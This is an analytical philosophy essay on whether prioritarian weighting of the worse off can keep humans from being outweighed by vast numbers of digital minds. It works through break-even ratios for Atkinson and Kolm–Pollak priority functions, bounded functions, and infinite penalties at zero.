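# Can Priority to the Worse Off Protect Humans from Being Outweighed by Vast Numbers of Digital Minds?

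## Prioritarianism and the prospect of very many digital minds

Prioritarianism is a view about what makes one outcome morally better than another. Like utilitarianism, it judges outcomes by adding up the well-being of everyone in them, but it gives more weight to a given gain or loss when it falls on someone who is badly off. Philosophers developed the view with human beings in mind. Digital minds, meaning computer-based systems with well-being of their own, may not exist yet, but they would pose an unusual challenge for prioritarianism because there might be so many of them.

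Suppose a policy would give each of several trillion digital minds a barely noticeable benefit, but take from each of 8 billion humans most of what makes life good. The humans would end up much worse off than the digital minds, so prioritarianism gives extra weight to each human's loss. But it still adds up the weighted gains and losses, and trillions of tiny gains can outweigh billions of severe losses even when each gain gets less weight. This is an example of swamping, where small gains to very many individuals outweigh large losses to fewer. How steeply would the weights have to fall as well-being rises to prevent it? And would anyone have reason to accept weights that steep if humans were not the ones in danger?

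Suppose a policy lowers the well-being of 8 billion humans from 50 to 10 and raises that of N digital minds from 100 to 100.1. The humans lose 40 each, or 320 billion in all. Under utilitarianism, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight, the policy is neither better nor worse when N is 3.2 trillion, and it is better when N is larger. The break-even ratio is therefore 400 digital minds per human. Any prioritarian view has a higher ratio, because the humans start lower and fall further.

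### Many minds or greedy minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could come to have claims of this size. Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and can keep buying hardware for as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs. A population that begins with a handful of expensive minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. The combined strength of the minds' claims would grow with their number. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin similarly argue that if developers have incentives to build conscious AI and nothing counteracts those incentives, easy copying could cause a population explosion.

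Digital minds may also need fewer resources than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, Shulman and Bostrom see a powerful argument for giving scarce energy to the digital minds. They apply the point to a universal basic income. If everyone receives the same amount, growth in the digital population pushes the payment below what a human needs to live. If the money is instead distributed according to how much benefit it brings, it goes to those with the lowest living costs, because a sum that supports a human for one more day might support a digital mind for a year.

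*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the research consultancy Arb Research, replies to the first half of this. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people think this is unfair. So a state could pay humans more because they need more. This seems right about what a state may do, but it leaves open whether a view that adds up benefits would recommend the higher payment when the same money could help thousands of others.

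Besides the threat from sheer numbers, Shulman and Bostrom describe the threat from a super-beneficiary, a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being. The idea builds on Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them to sacrifice everything. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Or it might have preferences that take no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars.

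"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine paths to super-beneficiaries and puts reproductive capacity first. The Arb Research critique correctly objects that this conflates two claims. If digital minds vastly outnumber humans, they will probably produce most of the world's well-being between them, but it doesn't follow that any one of them gets more out of a kilowatt-hour than a human does. The difference matters a good deal to a prioritarian, as the arithmetic below will show, but hardly at all to a utilitarian, who counts only total well-being. Derek Parfit had already noted that a large enough population can outweigh everyone else, as Nozick's utility monster does, without anyone having to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one.

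A rich enough world might avoid the choice. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would rate that at about 99.99% of the best possible result, and humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything. They do not explain the 90% figure, but presumably extra resources do little for people who already live very well. This split would be hard to maintain once the digital minds exist, because a total utilitarian would still see a reason to give them the last 0.01%.

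### How many, and how soon

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2025) uses two methods. One estimates the number of digital minds separately for each use, such as virtual friends, robot pets, AI employees and simulated characters. For each use, Shiller set ranges for when a viable product arrives, how many people might want it, how fast it spreads and what share of the products would qualify as minds, then ran simulations over those ranges. The medians add up to about 253 million digital minds in 2035, 561 million in 2040 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for 2050, hundreds of millions, which matches the use-by-use medians for 2035 to 2045 instead. The mean for 2050 is 12.1 billion, and setting every use at its 97.5th percentile gives 91 billion.

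Shiller's other method takes the world's projected AI computing power, multiplies it by the share that might run digital minds, and divides by the computation one mind needs. That requirement could range from about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second, for the small language model Llama-2 7B, to about 10¹⁵, a common estimate for the human brain. Assuming moderate chip growth and a share between 0.01% and 0.1%, the method gives 3 million to 20 billion minds active at once in 2050. Shiller defines digital minds by observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, so some or all of the systems in these counts might have no well-being.

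In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked about something closer to the morally relevant quantity. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that one would exist by 2040 and 50% by 2050. They then asked respondents to assume that the first one is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how many years later digital minds' combined welfare capacity would match that of a given number of humans.

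| Humans matched | Median years | Mean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

Unlike the medians, the means exclude people who answered "never", but a few respondents who expect very slow growth still raise the means considerably. One reason for expecting fast growth is that the computers used to train the first digital mind could immediately run many copies of it. Another consideration in the responses is that if each mind used about as much computation as a human brain, a trillion would need 10²⁷ operations per second, and this much "effective" computing power may well be available by then. Shiller's middle scenario has about 3 × 10²⁵ for all AI purposes in 2050, some thirty times less. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because effective computing power also counts gains from better algorithms, but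 the gap suggests that reaching a trillion minds depends heavily on very fast progress in efficiency. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably oversampled people who take digital minds seriously.

The trillions of digital minds in the example exceed most of these near-term estimates. Shiller's figures reach trillions only on generous assumptions, such as a tenth of all AI computing power running minds that each need no more of it than Llama-2 7B. The survey's median estimate of one trillion human-equivalents measures capacity, so 2 billion minds with 500 times a human's capacity each would be enough to reach it. (Respondents' median estimate was that minds with over 1,000 times human capacity would have only 7.5% of digital welfare ten years on.) However, the example needs trillions only because each digital mind gains so little. If each gained 10 points instead of 0.1, a utilitarian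 would be indifferent at four digital minds per human, or 32 billion in total, which is within Shiller's upper range.

### The prioritarian sum

Let w stand for how well an individual's whole life goes, as a number. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the plain sum w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. Prioritarianism, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives, first puts each number through a priority function g and ranks outcomes by

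g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ).

The function g is strictly increasing, so more well-being always adds moral value. It is also strictly concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before.

Parfit brought prioritarianism to philosophers' attention in a 1991 lecture, using a case of Thomas Nagel's. A parent with one healthy child and one with a serious health condition must choose between living in the city and living in the suburb. In the city, where the sick child can get treatment, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 and the sick child's 10. In the suburb, the levels would be 25 and 9. Utilitarianism favours the suburb because total well-being is 34 there and 30 in the city. Parfit proposed priority to the worse off as a reason for choosing the city.

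Whether a prioritarian must choose the city depends on g. With g(w) = ln w, the city scores 5.30 and the suburb 5.42, so the family should still move to the suburb. With the steeper g(w) = −1/w, the city scores slightly higher, at −0.150 to the suburb's −0.151. Versions of prioritarianism differ in how much priority they give to the worse off, and those that give less often agree with utilitarianism.

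Utilitarianism is one limit of this family, where g becomes linear. The other limit is leximin, which prefers the outcome that is better for the worst off, breaking ties by comparing the second worst off, and so on. Leximin picks the city because 10 is more than 9, and would do so even if the suburb raised the healthy child to a million. It would also reject the policy that takes humans from 50 to 10, however large N is.

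Between those limits, concavity reduces the moral value of each digital mind's gain, but it does not stop the gains of many minds from adding up. Take g(w) = ln w again. A super-beneficiary that rises from 100 to 1,000,000 adds about 9.2 units of moral value, and a human who falls from 50 to 10 subtracts about 1.6. Six such human losses outweigh the super-beneficiary's gain, whereas utilitarianism would require about 25,000. But however concave g is, a million copies that make the same gain from the same starting level add exactly a million times as much moral value as one copy.

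### Why this formula

Welfarist rankings, at least, leave less room than one might expect for other ways of favouring the worse off. A welfarist ranking counts two outcomes as equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and counts one as better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. It does not depend on which individual is at which level of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three further conditions.

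According to the Pigou–Dalton principle, it is an improvement to transfer well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one if the transfer shrinks the gap between them and no well-being is lost. For example, (7, 5, 25, 5) is better than (10, 2, 25, 5). Under utilitarianism, the two are equally good.

Under *separability*, people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better, so even a trillion digital minds would make no difference to a choice that affects only humans. Suppose two people could have wellbeing levels of 5 each, or 10 and 3, while two others stay at 5 either way. If 5 each is better, it must still be better when the two others are at 80 and 30 instead.

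*Continuity* requires that small enough changes do not overturn a verdict. If (1, 9, 12, 15) is better than (1, 7, 50, 100), it must stay better when everyone in it loses some sufficiently tiny amount. Leximin violates this requirement. It ranks the first distribution higher because the worst off tie at 1 and the second worst off have 9 rather than 7, but if the 1 in the first distribution falls even slightly, leximin ranks the second distribution higher.

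Any welfarist ranking that satisfies all three conditions must be prioritarian, a result for which the encyclopedia cites Matthew Adler. Because g is strictly increasing, each rise from 100 to 100.1 adds a positive amount, and enough of these rises will outweigh the human loss as long as g makes that loss finite. Protecting humans at every possible N without an infinite penalty therefore requires giving up one of the conditions or abandoning welfarism. Leximin violates continuity, while rules that weight people by their rank from worst off to best off violate separability.

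### What the argument takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts prioritarianism to human persons and leaves even animals to future research. Applying it to digital minds is a bigger step, and it assumes that they have well-being. If they do count, prioritarianism is indifferent to who has which level of well-being, so humans receive extra weight only when they are worse off, not because they are human.

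Humans are worse off than digital minds in the example, but that isn't guaranteed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that economic pressure might lead to obsolete minds being deleted frequently, so that enormous numbers of them live very short lives. If priority depends on lifetime well-being, those minds could be among the worst off of all, and giving priority to the worse off would then work against humans. About 20% of respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds' welfare to be negative on balance.

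The utilitarian and prioritarian sums are also undefined unless human and digital well-being lie on one scale. The Arb Research critique expresses doubt that one conscious mind can feel pleasures more intense than another's maximum, and some survey respondents questioned whether comparisons between such different minds mean anything. A commenter on the critique suggests a partial method, which is to start from a digital copy of a human brain, alter it step by step, and compare its experiences before and after each step. That might work for minds derived from human brains, but for minds with a very different structure, the common scale remains an assumption.

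The scale also needs a meaningful zero, such as the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. For some priority functions, where zero is placed can determine which option is better. Adding 100 to every number in Nagel's example leaves all the gains and losses unchanged, but with g(w) = −1/w, the better option changes from the city to the suburb.

Lastly, except in cases that explicitly vary the population, the same humans and digital minds exist whichever option is chosen. This sets aside whether anyone should create trillions of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom treat that as a separate question, and humans worried about being outweighed may do better to oppose creating so many.

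## How many small gains outweigh one large loss

Because the same individuals exist whether or not the policy goes ahead, a prioritarian can judge it by comparing two amounts: the moral value that the humans lose and the moral value that the digital minds gain. Let H be the number of humans, each falling from well-being h to h − L, and N the number of digital minds, each rising from d to d + δ. One human's loss costs g(h) − g(h − L), and one mind's gain adds g(d + δ) − g(d). The policy makes things better overall when

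N × [g(d + δ) − g(d)] > H × [g(h) − g(h − L)].

Dividing both sides by H, and then by the bracket on the left, turns this into N/H > R, where

R = [g(h) − g(h − L)] / [g(d + δ) − g(d)].

R is the break-even ratio, at which the two options are equally good. Utilitarianism has g(w) = w, so its R is L/δ. This gives the ratio of 400 for the policy that lowers humans' welfare from 50 to 10 and raises digital minds' welfare from 100 to 100.1.

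### Some number of minds is always enough

R is finite for every priority function with finite values. Its numerator is the difference between two finite numbers, and its denominator is positive because d + δ is higher than d and g is strictly increasing. A large enough N therefore always makes N/H exceed R.

The proof doesn't depend on concavity or on the size of the gain. Even if the priority function is nearly flat at 100 and δ is a billionth of a point, the denominator is still positive. Putting a ceiling on g doesn't change this, because a strictly increasing function still rises with every gain, however slightly. The proof fails only if g is minus infinity at the level the humans fall to, as ln w is at zero.

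Under prioritarianism, trivial benefits to enough of the best-off people can outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne call this property questionable in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. Utilitarianism has the same property, and they note that one could take it as a sign that prioritarianism doesn't give the worse off enough priority.

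*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) describes the same problem with future generations in place of digital minds. Suppose all generations would be equally well off, but the present one could make a sacrifice that gives every later generation the same benefit. Prioritarianism favours the sacrifice whenever there are enough future generations, and leximin never does.

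A finite R can still be too large to reach in practice. The priority function g(w) = −w⁻⁴⁹/49 puts R at about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in the example, which is more minds per human than there are atoms in the Earth. A prioritarian can therefore protect humans with a finite R, as long as it exceeds the number of digital minds per human that could ever exist. The important question is how steep g must be to make R that large.

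### How much concavity adds

R is easier to understand as the utilitarian ratio multiplied by a correction for priority:

R = (L/δ) × (moral value lost per unit of human well-being ÷ moral value gained per unit of digital well-being).

On a graph of g, these two amounts are average slopes, one from h − L to h and the other from d to d + δ. Because g is strictly concave, its slope falls as well-being rises. If the humans start no better off than the minds, their stretch of the graph ends at or below the point where the minds' stretch begins, so the average slope is steeper for the humans. The correction is then greater than 1, and R is greater than L/δ. The correction is also finite, because both slopes are positive and finite.

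With g(w) = −1/w, the function that made the city the better choice in Nagel's example, a human's fall from 50 to 10 lowers the sum of g(w) by 1/10 − 1/50 = 0.08, or 0.002 per unit of well-being. A digital mind's rise from 100 to 100.1 adds 1/100 − 1/100.1 ≈ 0.00000999, or 0.0000999 per unit. A unit of human loss therefore counts about 20 times as much as a unit of digital gain, and R rises from 400 to about 8,010.

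### Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak functions

In each of the two main families of priority functions, a single number sets how much priority the worse off get.

An Atkinson function has the form g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for any positive γ other than 1, and ln w when γ = 1. The function −1/w is the case γ = 2. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich 2015) explains that under these functions, a small benefit to one person counts K^γ times as much as the same benefit to someone K times better off. A small benefit to someone at well-being level 10 therefore counts 10 times as much as the same benefit to someone at level 100 when γ = 1, 100 times as much when γ = 2, and 1,000 times as much when γ = 3. Atkinson functions approach utilitarianism as γ shrinks to zero and leximin as γ grows without limit.

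A Kolm–Pollak function has the form g(w) = −e^(−βw), with β above zero. The relative weight of two people depends on the difference between their wellbeing levels, whereas with Atkinson functions it depends on the ratio. Someone x points worse off gets e^(βx) times as much weight. With β = 0.1, a person's weight rises by about 10.5% for each point they lose, whether they fall from 100 to 99 or from 11 to 10.

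The table applies both families to the example. Its figures and the other values of R, γ and β for the example are original calculations from the formula, not results from the literature.

| Priority function | Moral value one human loses | Moral value one mind gains | R | Minds needed against 8 billion humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 40 | 0.1 | 400 | 3.2 trillion |
| Atkinson, γ = 0.5 | 7.82 | 0.0100 | 782 | 6.3 trillion |
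| Atkinson, γ = 1 | 1.61 | 0.00100 | 1,610 | 13 trillion |
| Atkinson, γ = 2 | 0.0800 | 9.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 8,010 | 64 trillion |
| Atkinson, γ = 3 | 0.00480 | 9.99 × 10⁻⁸ | 48,000 | 380 trillion |
| Atkinson, γ = 4 | 3.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.98 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 331,000 | 2.7 quadrillion |
| Atkinson, γ = 5 | 2.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.98 × 10⁻¹² | 2.5 million | 20 quadrillion |
| Kolm–Pollak, β = 0.05 | 0.524 | 3.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 15,600 | 120 trillion |
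| Kolm–Pollak, β = 0.1 | 0.361 | 4.52 × 10⁻⁷ | 799,000 | 6.4 quadrillion |

(Only the ratio between the two middle columns matters. Their absolute sizes can't be compared from one row to the next, because each function has its own units of moral value.)

If each mind gained 10 points instead, a utilitarian would need only four minds per human, while R would be about 17 with γ = 1, 88 with γ = 2 and 31,500 with γ = 5. Mild priority can then make a practical difference. If all 91 billion digital minds in Shiller's high-end estimate for 2050 had well-being, their gains would outweigh the human loss for a utilitarian, but with γ = 1, about 135 billion minds would be needed to outweigh it.

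Both families are sensitive to the scale of well-being, in different ways. Results from an Atkinson function depend on where zero is set, as Nagel's example showed for −1/w. If zero were 100 points lower in the original example, the humans would fall from 150 to 110 and the minds would rise from 200 to 200.1. With γ = 5, R would then be about 3,900 instead of 2.5 million. A value of γ therefore means little unless we also specify what level of well-being counts as zero.

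Atkinson functions also can't handle negative well-being, which some digital minds might have. Adler and Treich suggest setting the zero point at or below the worst life in any of the outcomes being compared, although they leave this open to debate. A very low zero point avoids negative numbers but weakens the protection that a given γ provides.

Kolm–Pollak functions allow negative levels and give the same R wherever zero is set, but R depends on the size of the unit. If every number in the original example doubles, as it would on a scale with units half as large, R with β = 0.05 goes from 15,600 to 799,000. Atkinson ratios don't change. Adler and Treich count this dependence on units against functions outside the Atkinson family. The two scales give the same ranking of who is better off, the same comparisons of differences in well-being and the same ratios, and it is hard to see what other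 fact about well-being could justify a different verdict. A defender of Kolm–Pollak functions could reply that β should halve whenever the numbers double. That restores the old verdict, but then nobody can tell from β alone how much priority the worse off get.

### A thousand minds per human, or a million

Solving the formula for γ gives the priority needed to protect humans against a given number of digital minds. At 1,000 minds per human, an Atkinson function rejects the policy if γ is above about 0.67. At a million per human, γ has to be above about 4.55, so this thousandfold increase in minds raises the required γ less than sevenfold. The required γ is about 7.8 at a billion per human and about 11 at a trillion.

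The required γ grows this slowly because γ is an exponent. After the loss, humans are at 10 and the minds are ten times better off, so a further unit of human loss counts about 10^γ times as much as a unit of digital gain. Most of the moral cost of the loss comes from near the bottom of the fall, and for γ of 3 or more,

R ≈ 100 × 10^γ / (γ − 1)

is accurate to within about 4%. The 100 is the humans' final level divided by the gain, 10/0.1. Raising γ by 1 multiplies R by a factor that gets closer to ten as γ rises. So each tenfold increase in the number of minds per human requires only a fixed addition to γ, slightly more than 1. In other words, the required γ grows roughly with the logarithm of the population ratio.

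Kolm–Pollak functions show the same pattern. The humans fall to a level 90 points below the minds' starting level, so R contains the factor e^(90β), and the required β rises from about 0.013 at a thousand minds per human to about 0.103 at a million.

In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025) ask how far one person can fall before the combined moral value of two people's positions drops, if the other person starts at the same level and rises without limit. The paper uses incomes, but the argument applies to any suitable measure of how well off people are. With an Atkinson function and γ above 1, the person who loses always keeps at least a share 2^(1/(1−γ)) of the starting level, or 3^(1/(1−γ)) if two others rise without limit. With a Kolm–Pollak function, the answer is again a logarithm. The largest permissible loss is (ln 2)/β against one gainer and (ln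 3)/β against two, provided the person has that much to lose.

The same algebra works for any number of gainers m, with m + 1 in place of the 2 or the 3. To guarantee someone half of their starting level, γ must be 2 against one gainer, about 11 against a thousand and about 21 against a million. To cap a loss at 40 points, β must be about 0.17 against a thousand gainers and 0.35 against a million. β doubles because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. These values are higher than those in the original example, where each mind gains only 0.1, because here the gains have no limit.

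The required γ grows slowly with the number of minds, which makes it easier for priority to protect humans, but the thresholds of 0.67 and 4.55 apply only to a fall from 50 to 10. With a million minds per human, a prioritarian with γ = 5 rejects that fall in exchange for a gain of 0.1 to each mind, but accepts a fall from 50 to 13 for the same gain. With the same number of minds, preventing a fall below 40 requires a γ of about 11.2. The minds are only 2.5 times better off than humans at 40, so each extra unit of γ multiplies the humans' relative weight at that level by 2.5 instead of 10. The required γ still grows with the logarithm of the number of minds, but more than twice as fast as for the fall to 10. Whether anyone has independent reason to accept a γ of 11, or even 5, is a separate question.

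### Only the ratio counts

The verdict depends on the numbers of minds and humans only through their ratio, N/H. One thousand minds against one human therefore gives the same result as 8 trillion against 8 billion, with the dividing line at a γ of about 0.67 in both cases. This follows from *replication invariance*, the condition that copying every individual in both outcomes the same number of times doesn't change how the outcomes rank. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that prioritarianism satisfies this condition because making k copies of everyone multiplies each outcome's total by k, so the larger total remains larger. Because of separability, N includes only the minds that the policy affects, however many others exist.

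This makes the choice easier to think about, because few people have reliable intuitions about 8 trillion minds. We can instead ask whether it would be better for one person to fall from 50 to 10 so that 1,000 people at 100 can each gain 0.1. A prioritarian whose g favours the gains in that small case must also favour them when all 8 billion humans lose and 8 trillion digital minds gain, because the sum contains no extra penalty for a loss that falls on the entire human species.

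According to *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto 2025), if a ranking satisfies replication invariance, one badly off person's gain or loss affects the overall evaluation in proportion to 1/n, where n is the population size. In the prioritarian case, dividing the sum by n turns it into an average without changing the ranking of outcomes with the same population. With a thousand digital minds per human, humans supply one in every 1,001 terms of that average, and with a million they supply one in every 1,000,001. A fixed priority function can compensate by giving each unit of human loss more weight, but that weight stays the same while humans' share of the terms can shrink without limit. Sakamoto instead lets the priority function change with population size, which means giving up replication invariance.

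### When the digital minds are worse off

Priority raises R only if well-being carries more weight at the levels where the humans lose than at the levels where the digital minds gain. Suppose that the minds rise from 5 to 5.1, while the humans fall from 50 to 10 as before. Even after their loss, the humans are better off than the minds. The utilitarian ratio is 400 again, but R is only about 81 with γ = 1 and about 20 with γ = 2. The curve is steeper over the minds' gain than over the humans' loss, so the correction for priority is now less than 1.

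If the minds start between 10 and 50, either result is possible. Priority helps the humans if well-being carries more weight, on average, over their fall than over the minds' rise. With γ = 1, this happens when the minds start above about 24.8. The cut-off drops to about 22.3 with γ = 2 and about 17.4 with γ = 5, because a higher γ places more of the loss's moral weight near the bottom of the fall. So priority can help humans who start better off than the digital minds, as long as their loss takes them far enough below the minds.

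Climate policy has a similar reversal. Economists measure the harm from emissions by the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from one more unit of emissions. Adler and Treich show that if future generations will be better off than the present one, prioritarianism gives a lower social cost of carbon than utilitarianism does, because the damage falls on people whose well-being carries less weight. If later generations will instead be poorer because the economy shrinks, a project that transfers wealth to them is worth more under prioritarianism than under utilitarianism. Digital minds could likewise have weaker or stronger claims under prioritarianism than under utilitarianism, depending on how well their lives go.

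Giving more priority to the worse off makes the reversal more severe. With a γ of 5, if the digital minds start at 100, even two million of them per human, each gaining 0.1, don't outweigh a human's fall from 50 to 10. If they start at 5, R is about 0.8, so a gain of 0.1 to a single digital mind outweighs that fall.

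## What a ceiling or an infinite penalty in the priority function changes

Raising γ or β increases the break-even ratio for the fall from 50 to 10 but never makes it infinite. A priority function can also have a ceiling, which limits how much value one digital mind can add, however happy it becomes. Enough minds can still outweigh any finite loss to humans. Another option is an infinite penalty when someone falls to a certain level of well-being. No number of minds can outweigh that penalty, but it applies only at that one level.

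### Many small gains, or a few enormous ones

Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, distinguishes two ways in which gains to some people can outweigh a severe harm to someone worse off. In "Numbers Win", an extreme form of swamping, enough gainers outweigh the harm however small each gain is. In "Large Benefits Win", a fixed number of gainers outweigh the harm because each gains an enormous amount. Trillions of digital minds gaining 0.1 each are a case of Numbers Win, and a single super-beneficiary is a case of Large Benefits Win.

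Nojoumian thinks that prioritarians have to accept Numbers Win, because otherwise the tiniest benefit to a worse-off person would outweigh any benefits to others. But they can avoid Large Benefits Win by choosing a bounded priority function. All Kolm–Pollak functions are bounded, and so are Atkinson functions with γ above 1. In both cases, g is negative and approaches a ceiling of zero as well-being rises.

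When g has a ceiling, as g(w) = −1/w does, every gain in well-being still adds moral value, but the additions shrink so fast that their total stays below a fixed amount. A digital mind that rises from 100 to 1,000 adds 90% of all the moral value that gains above 100 could add. Any further rise, even to a million or more, adds less than the remaining 10%.

### Why the ceiling works against one problem only

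Suppose that g has a ceiling c, and that a policy benefits n individuals and harms one. A beneficiary who starts at level w can add less than c − g(w), and the worst-off beneficiary has the most room to rise. If that beneficiary starts at b, all n of them together add less than

n × [c − g(b)].

(Nojoumian's paper has b here where it should have g(b).) For a fixed n, this limit is finite. If the loss from harming the victim can exceed any finite amount, some harm is too great for these n beneficiaries to outweigh, no matter how much they gain. Without a ceiling, even one beneficiary's gain can exceed any finite loss, so Large Benefits Win holds.

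The limit grows in proportion to n, so a ceiling doesn't block Numbers Win.

The proof also needs g to have no lower bound. Nojoumian treats this as a property of priority functions in general, but √w is strictly increasing and strictly concave, and it never goes below zero when well-being is non-negative. The assumption is correct if g is defined for every real number. Since g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, it has an upward-sloping tangent that it never rises above. That tangent falls without limit as well-being decreases, so g does too.

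To rule out Large Benefits Win, g must have a ceiling and no floor, so a ceiling alone is not enough if there is a worst possible life. Take the Kolm–Pollak function with β = 0.05, and suppose that nobody can fall below zero. The worst possible harm to a human at 50 then reduces total priority-weighted value by 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 0.918. A mind at 100 can add almost e^(−5), or about 0.0067. A fixed group of 137 such minds could therefore outweigh any possible harm to that human.

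### Eight minds per human, or nine

With γ = 2, a digital mind at welfare level 100 contributes −0.01 to the sum, and the ceiling of zero means that raising its welfare can't add more than 0.01. A human's fall from 50 to 10 lowers the sum by 0.08. Eight such minds per human therefore fall just short of outweighing the human loss, however much they gain, while nine can outweigh it if each rises above 900.

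The minds outweigh the human loss only if there are more of them per human than the number shown in the table. The table's figures and the other numerical results for the example in this section are calculated from the formulas.

| Priority function | Each mind gains 0.1 | Each mind gains without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, γ = 1 (no ceiling) | 1,610 | No minimum |
| Atkinson, γ = 1.1 | 1,870 | 0.19 |
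| Atkinson, γ = 2 | 8,010 | 8 |
| Atkinson, γ = 3 | 48,000 | 96 |
| Atkinson, γ = 5 | 2.5 million | 9,984 |
| Kolm–Pollak, β = 0.05 | 15,600 | 78 |
| Kolm–Pollak, β = 0.1 | 799,000 | 7,955 |

A ceiling guarantees that some harms are too great for a group of fixed size to outweigh, but the fall from 50 to 10 may not be one of them. With γ = 1.1, a single mind with a large enough gain can outweigh that fall for five humans. Both γ = 1.1 and γ = 3 give functions with ceilings, but γ = 3 protects humans much more because its function is steeper.

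Conversely, a function without a ceiling can still give humans a lot of protection. Under ln w, one super-beneficiary could outweigh the losses of all 8 billion humans only by reaching a level of well-being that takes about 5.6 billion digits to write down. With γ = 0.5, a level of about 10²¹ would be enough. If no mind could get anywhere near the level needed under ln w, that function would protect humans from a lone super-beneficiary about as well as a bounded one would.

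The ceiling makes a bigger difference when there are about as many super-beneficiaries as humans. With one mind per human, the policy is better under ln w if each mind rises above 500, but worse under γ = 2 however high they rise. But digital minds are easy to copy, so their number is unlikely to stay fixed. With a thousand minds per human, the policy is better under γ = 2 once each mind gains about 0.81.

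### Is a ceiling worth having?

Nojoumian argues that people who want to limit aggregation have the same reasons to reject Large Benefits Win as Numbers Win. A severe harm might violate someone's integrity or rights, push them below a sufficient level of well-being, or differ so much in size from the benefits that weighing the two seems illegitimate. If these are good reasons not to trade severe harm to one person for small benefits to many, they may also be good reasons not to trade it for enormous benefits to a few people who are already well off.

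This is plausible, but it only partly supports a bounded function, which still allows Numbers Win. Someone who thinks a severe harm violates a person's rights is unlikely to be satisfied with a rule that forbids the harm when eight others benefit but permits it when nine do.

Some philosophers dismiss the intuition against Numbers Win because people are bad at imagining very large populations. Large Benefits Win involves no large populations, so one could accept this dismissal and still want a ceiling. But a life at well-being level one million is also hard to imagine. Nojoumian acknowledges this and replies that aversion to Large Benefits Win follows from modest judgments about small gains and losses, citing a calibration result from Nebel and Stefánsson's *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*. Nebel and Stefánsson, however, present that result as a problem for prioritarianism,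 and find it implausible that the moral value of well-being has a ceiling.

Nojoumian's remaining argument is that bounded prioritarianism is the best available compromise, because it avoids both one extreme form of aggregation and absolute priority to the worse off. But in a conflict between two individuals, it can come close to absolute priority. With γ = 2, if a human at 10 would lose 0.91, no gain to a single mind at 100 can outweigh that loss. If the mind starts at a million, a human loss of about 0.0001 is enough to outweigh any gain to it. Nebel and Stefánsson make a similar objection. It seems extreme to them that such a small loss can outweigh an arbitrarily large gain, and a principled reason for a ceiling wouldn't make that any more reasonable.

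Defenders of a ceiling can reply that the verdict still depends on numbers, as it doesn't under leximin. Two minds at 100 can outweigh the human's loss of 0.91 if each slightly more than doubles its well-being. This is a real difference from leximin, but it brings back the problem of numbers. (Nojoumian's ceiling applies to each individual separately, unlike a cap on the combined value of many small gains, which could block Numbers Win.)

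### An infinite penalty at zero

Atkinson functions with γ of at least 1 fall without limit as well-being approaches zero. They are undefined at zero, so Adler and Treich exclude outcomes in which someone is at zero. If we instead set g(0) to minus infinity, pushing one human from 50 to zero is an infinite moral loss. Each digital mind's gain is finite, so no number of gains can make up for that loss.

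The penalty is finite when γ is below 1. When γ = 0.5, the penalty for a human's fall from 50 to zero is about 14.1, and about 1,415 digital minds per human can outweigh it by gaining 0.1 each.

Adler and Treich call zero a "point of absolute priority" for every Atkinson function, including those with γ below 1. The weight of a very small gain to someone at level w is w^(−γ), which grows without limit as w approaches zero. When γ is below 1, the weight grows slowly enough near zero that a rise from zero to 50 has finite value. When γ is 1 or more, even a rise from zero to one millionth has infinite value.

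Some prioritarians would reject an infinite penalty. Lumer (2005), in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, defines prioritarianism as giving more weight to changes for the badly off, "though not infinitely more", and excludes functions whose weights become infinite at the lowest welfare levels. Lumer favours exponential functions, whose weights are finite at zero.

### Just above zero

The infinite penalty gives humans no absolute protection at any level above zero. Under ln w, a human's fall from 50 to one millionth lowers total value by ln(50,000,000), or about 17.7. A digital mind that rises from 100 to 100.1 adds about 0.0009995. About 17,700 such minds per human outweigh the fall, only eleven times as many as for the fall to 10. Each time the humans' final level is divided by ten again, the number required grows by only about 2,300.

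A million minds per human can outweigh any fall that leaves a human's w above roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴³³, a number with over 430 zeros after the decimal point. The function ln w therefore allows the minds to take practically everything from the humans.

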